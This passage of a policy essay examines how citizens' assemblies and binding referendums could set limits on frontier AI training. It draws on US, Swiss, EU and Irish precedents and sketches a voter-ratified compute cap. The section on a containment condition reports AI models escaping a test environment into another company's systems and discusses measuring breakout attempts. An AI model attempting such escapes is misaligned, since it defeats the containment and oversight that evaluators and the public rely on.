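Domestic regulation would be harder. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, expresses doubt that an independent regulator could work in a one-party state, where officials and the businesses they support can put pressure on it. That makes foreign inspection more important, but probably also less welcome in Beijing, judging by the *Global Times*'s hostile reaction to Amodei's plan.

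The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged both governments to use their September 2026 summit to start creating time for safety work. Axios reported that they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step limits how fast anyone trains a model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the best outcomes in its role-playing exercises depended on building trust over years, which is a long time if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months.

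Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to act as a witness that all sides trust. Chinese residents could in principle be members. In 2005, the township of Zeguo in eastern China asked a random sample of residents to discuss and rank 30 proposed public works, and the local government funded the most popular ones. But roads and sewers are a much safer subject than national AI strategy. Members from China might not feel free to criticise their government, and other countries would discount what they said. Beijing would also have to accept a plan co-written by Tang, who is Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

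## How could a binding public decision be organised?

Voters in an American state or in Switzerland could already pass a binding rule on frontier AI, but Congress could override the state rule, and the Swiss rule would cover only a small part of the industry. The citizens' assemblies that reformers have proposed for AI would mostly give advice. A binding national decision would probably need an assembly to work out the terms and a law that takes effect only if voters approve it.

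### What American voters can bind

The United States has no national referendum because its Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law. In January 1938 the House of Representatives voted 209 to 188 against taking up an amendment that would have required a national vote before the country joined a foreign war. Voters have no direct part in amending the Constitution either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that Ohio could not make its approval of an amendment depend on a referendum.

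The United States came closest to a binding national vote in 1933, when it repealed Prohibition. Congress sent the repeal amendment to special state conventions instead of state legislatures. Voters elected the delegates, most of whom had declared in advance whether they supported repeal, and enough states ratified the amendment in less than ten months. Congress could do the same with an amendment on AI, but the amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then ratification by 38 of the 50 states.

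A farm law of the 1930s offers an easier model. It let the government require inspections at a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers who voted agreed. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1939, reasoning that Congress had made the law itself and had only set a condition for when it would apply. Congress could in theory pass a complete law on frontier AI that takes effect only if most voters approve it. No court has considered the idea for a national electorate.

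A state vote is easier to arrange, but federal law can pre-empt, or override, a state law even when voters passed it themselves. Congress can do this explicitly, or a court can find that the state law conflicts with a federal one or enters a field that Congress has reserved for itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Congress is not known to have passed such a ban since. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

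Courts may uphold or strike down a state law depending on the state's reasons for passing it. In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal regulators have exclusive control over nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds. If Congress made AI safety an exclusively federal matter too, courts might uphold a state limit justified by electricity prices, though they would strike down one justified by the risk of extinction.

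State voters can also influence companies elsewhere by regulating what those companies sell in the state. In 2018 Californians passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Pork producers from other states sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 2023. California could not use a similar law to forbid a training run in Texas, but it might be able to stop a company from selling Californians a model that had not undergone a required safety test.

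California's legislature can't change a law passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. This rule would protect a limit on AI from lobbyists, but it could also keep a compute threshold in place long after the threshold had stopped making sense.

Cities have the least power, because a state can overrule them. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in November 2014 with about 59% of the vote. Six months later the state barred cities from banning fracking, and Denton repealed its ban.

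Some questions may be off limits to voters at every level. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that regulating the contents of a model's constitution runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A ballot measure that listed the values Claude must express would have this problem. A cap on training would probably be easier to defend, because it restricts the amount of computing regardless of what the model outputs.

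### Switzerland and the European Union

A Swiss popular initiative begins with a committee of 7 to 27 citizens, who submit a proposed constitutional amendment to the federal administration. They then have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures. Parliament can declare the proposal invalid if it covers more than one subject or violates the most basic rules of international law. It can't rewrite the text, but it can put a counter-proposal beside it on the ballot. Voters may accept both and say which they prefer if both pass.

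Parliament has 30 months to deal with the proposal, and the government then has ten months to hold the vote. An initiative can therefore take 58 months from the first signature, or longer if parliament writes a counter-proposal.

A Swiss initiative needs a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, which makes 23, so an initiative needs at least 12. In 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human-rights abuses abroad won 50.7% of the popular vote but only eight and a half cantonal votes, and failed. Appenzell Innerrhoden, with about 16,000 people, has half a vote, while Zurich, with about 1.6 million, has one, so each resident of Appenzell Innerrhoden has about 50 times as much weight in the cantonal count as a resident of Zurich.

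Parliament usually has to turn a successful initiative into detailed law. In 2014 Swiss voters narrowly approved immigration quotas, which conflicted with the country's agreement with the European Union on free movement. Parliament then passed a much milder law that gave local jobseekers some priority. Swiss courts can't strike down a federal law, even if it doesn't do what the constitution requires. An initiative on AI could bind the Zurich research offices of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies could move that work to another country.

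The European Citizens' Initiative can't bind anyone, because the EU treaties only let citizens "invite" the European Commission to propose a law. More than 1.7 million people signed a request by the anti-abortion campaign One of Us to end EU funding for research that destroys human embryos, but the Commission refused in 2014. The campaign sued, and the EU's courts confirmed that the Commission may decide for itself whether to propose a law. Even if the Commission had agreed, national governments and the European Parliament would still have had to pass the law.

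### How Ireland moved from an assembly to a vote

Ireland has already linked a citizens' assembly to a binding vote on abortion. Its constitution had protected the unborn since 1983, which made abortion illegal in almost every case. Only a referendum could change this, and politicians had long avoided holding one.

In July 2016 parliament voted to set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Members spent five weekends on abortion and heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. In April 2017 they voted in stages. First, 87% said the constitution should not keep the clause as it stood. Then 56% voted to replace it rather than delete it, and 57% wanted the replacement to let parliament make the law. Finally, 64% said abortion should be available without restriction as to reason, though most of those wanted a time limit.

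A committee of 21 members of parliament then spent three months on the assembly's report and recommended deleting the clause without replacing it and allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government accepted the 12-week limit but, after legal advice, chose to replace the clause, as the assembly had proposed. It also published an outline of the law it would introduce if voters agreed. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted yes on a turnout of 64%. Abortion services began the following January.

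Landemore and colleagues cite the Irish assemblies on marriage and abortion as having led to referendums and constitutional change. The assemblies may have persuaded few voters directly, since polls already showed support for reform. They probably had more effect on politicians, who learned that ordinary people would go further than politicians had expected. Elected members could object in committee, and voters could see from the outline law what a yes vote would mean.

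Holding a citizens' assembly before a referendum doesn't guarantee a yes vote. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments on the family and on care, with 68% and 74% voting no, although both grew out of a citizens' assembly on gender equality. The government had changed the assembly's wording, and many campaigners who supported the aim disliked the new version.

In France, a planned referendum on a proposal from the citizens' convention on climate never took place. President Macron had promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. One proposal was to add climate protection to the constitution, and both chambers of parliament had to approve identical wording before voters could decide. The Senate rejected the wording that the state "guarantees" protection of the environment, and the government gave up on the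 referendum in July 2021. Macron's promise had no legal force, so the convention's members could not enforce it.

### The proposals for AI

| Proposal | Members | Question | Force | Who pays | If ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore, August 2026 | Chatbot users first, then lottery-chosen assemblies | What AI is for, what it must never do and who governs it | Moral and political | AI companies, then governments | Lost reputation and exclusion from joint research and chip deals |
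| Landemore and Tang, September 2026 | A cross-section of humanity, independent of labs and states | The pace of frontier AI | Trust between rivals | No known plan | No known penalty |
| Xiyue, August 2026 | A citizens' assembly of unspecified size | Acceptable risk, limits on emergency action and whether officials kept to them | Limits on officials, with no legal mechanism | Not specified | Not specified |
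| Frazier, June 2026 | 100 Americans for two years | Which three model constitutions to approve | A condition of federal contracts | Not specified | The company loses those contracts |

Landemore's August plan has three tiers. The first is the chatbot consultation, which would produce a draft global constitution for AI, with separate results for regions that disagree. In the second, people from many countries would discuss the draft with one another online. Her precedent is Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, which involved nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. The third tier would be local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly under the United Nations that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

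Landemore compares the document's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for breaking. She concedes that a text based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. But courts and governments backed those constitutions from the start. The penalties she lists would work best against countries that rely on others for chips. The United States has less to fear from exclusion because its companies design most of the advanced chips, and its refusal would do the most damage.

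Her September proposal with Tang is more directly about pace. But a group of citizens cannot detect a secret training run on its own, so its assurance to rivals could be no better than the evidence inspectors gave it.

Xiyue's post is best read as a description of which tasks suit an assembly. Xiyue leaves technical diagnosis to specialists, partly because sharing the details of an incident with a large group could spread dangerous information. A law would also have to specify who appoints the assembly and what happens to an official it finds at fault.

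Frazier's council has the clearest sanction. Members would choose among constitutions proposed by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, would test how models trained on each candidate behave. Frazier expects few companies to decline all three constitutions, partly because private customers may come to want the same standard.

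Relying on contracts avoids a direct legal command, but it may not avoid every constitutional objection. McMullan and Frazier count federal purchasing rules among the government's efforts to dictate the values of AI models. The council would also have no control over the pace of AI development, since a company could adopt one of the three constitutions and still train its next model on the same schedule.

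In 2024, Connected by Data set out five templates for global deliberation. In one, citizens would review the results of AI summits and scientific reports. The others were an independent global assembly, a series of local dialogues around the world, an online process that uses technology to combine people's views, and sessions on AI within assemblies on other subjects. All five are advisory. The review has an advantage because summit hosts would be expecting the citizens' report, while an independent assembly would have to find a government willing to act on its report.

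One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly and public ownership of governing stakes in powerful AI companies. A public body with enough voting shares could slow a company's training through its board, without a new law on AI. But buying such stakes would cost a great deal, and the public would then profit from faster AI development.

### A pause that voters ratify

None of these proposals covers every step from deliberation to a binding limit on training. The following design does, but it is only an illustration, with invented dates and numbers. It is set in the United States because Congress can regulate most of the frontier companies.

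1. In January 2027 Congress creates three panels of 100 residents, chosen by lottery. It asks them whether companies should pause frontier training and what must be true before they may resume.
2. From April to August the panels meet separately. They hear different speakers but vote on the same list of possible conditions, which makes their answers comparable. A condition goes forward if at least two panels adopt it.
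3. A congressional committee turns the conditions into a complete law by February 2028 and explains in public any change it makes. Congress passes the law, but it doesn't yet apply.
4. In November 2028, on the day of the presidential election, voters decide whether the law should take effect. A simple majority of those who answer is enough.
5. If they say yes, from January 2029 no company may train a model with more than 10^28 operations. Work on smaller models continues, and existing models stay in use.
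6. Independent evaluators test the companies' models and security. The cap ends 30 days after they report that a company's systems meet every condition, for that company only. It ends for everyone after two years unless voters renew it in November 2030.

Suppose the panels adopt a containment condition under which a company may resume once evaluators are 95% confident that its best model tries to break out of its test environment in fewer than one test in 1,000. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) describes a breakout of this kind, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

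If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no attempt in n independent tests would be 0.999^n. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 tests, so a model that got through 3,000 without an attempt would meet the condition. But a company that ran a million such tasks a day could still see up to 1,000 attempts a day. A limit of one in a million would be far safer, but would need about three million tests without an attempt. Citizens can reasonably choose between these limits once someone has explained what each would mean in practice.

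The pause would expire after two years because its conditions might never be met. California's nuclear moratorium was still in force in 2025, almost half a century after it began, because lifting it depended on a federal decision about waste that never came. Under this design, developers can meet the conditions through their own work, and extending the pause beyond two years requires fresh consent. The expiry gives companies a reason to wait out the pause instead of improving their safety, though any company that met the conditions early would get a head start on its rivals.

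The schedule takes 22 months from the first law to the vote, the same as Ireland's. Anthropic reported that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 45-fold over the 22 months. Congress might need a temporary limit in the meantime, and the panels should probably meet again in mid-2028 to check that their conditions still make sense.

### Where the design could fail

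The cap depends on what counts as one model. A company could train a model with 0.9 × 10^28 operations, stop, and then train it further with the same number, claiming that neither run broke the limit. The limit would have to cover all the operations behind a model, including those used to train any earlier model whose answers it learned from. The cap would also become looser as training methods improve. If the number of operations needed for the same result halved each year, a model trained at the cap after two years would be as capable as one that would have needed four times as many at the start. Congress could let a regulator lower the cap, but then officials would be setting a limit that voters had never seen, so it would be better for voters to approve the rule for adjusting it.

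Secrecy makes it hard for the public to know whether the conditions have been met. Evaluators can't publish the details of a security flaw that thieves might use, but if they publish only a verdict, voters have to take it on trust. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, describe nine closed Senate forums on AI that gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators and left no comprehensive public record. They think the secrecy helped to stall legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. As a compromise, evaluators could publish the number of tests, the failures and any disagreement among themselves, and let a second team check the confidential material. The panels could review the process afterwards, as Xiyue suggests.

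The evaluators could also come to depend on the companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave risky securities high ratings while taking fees from the banks that issued them. A regulator could avoid the same conflict by assigning the evaluators and having every frontier company pay into a common fund. This wouldn't solve the shortage of people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies or hope to. Evaluators who believe that nobody should ever build superintelligence could be biased in the other direction and keep finding reasons to extend the pause.

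The panels also need protection. Frazier proposes that experts in government and industry compile the training materials for his council, which would give the companies influence over what members learn. Selection by lottery can also go wrong, as Ireland's assembly discovered in early 2018 when it found that a recruiter had brought in seven replacement members through friends and family. They had attended only one weekend, after the work on abortion was over, but they might have changed the result of a close vote.

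Enforcement is the weakest part. President Trump could veto the law, and he has dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated. According to Eunews, the White House adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. Even if the law passed and voters approved it, a later administration could decline to prosecute violations. Congress could reduce this risk by letting companies sue a rival that exceeds the cap, since they lose the most when a rival cheats.

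Congress could also repeal the whole law by an ordinary vote with the president's agreement. One Congress can't bind the next, even by holding a referendum under an ordinary law. Members might hesitate to overturn a national vote, as British MPs hesitated after the 2016 Brexit referendum, but only a constitutional amendment would legally prevent them.

The law would not bind developers in other countries. Eunews reports that Amodei thinks democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. The law could therefore end the pause early if a foreign developer passed the cap. But the evidence would probably come from intelligence agencies, and a president who wanted to end the pause could do so by announcing that China had passed the cap, without showing voters the proof.
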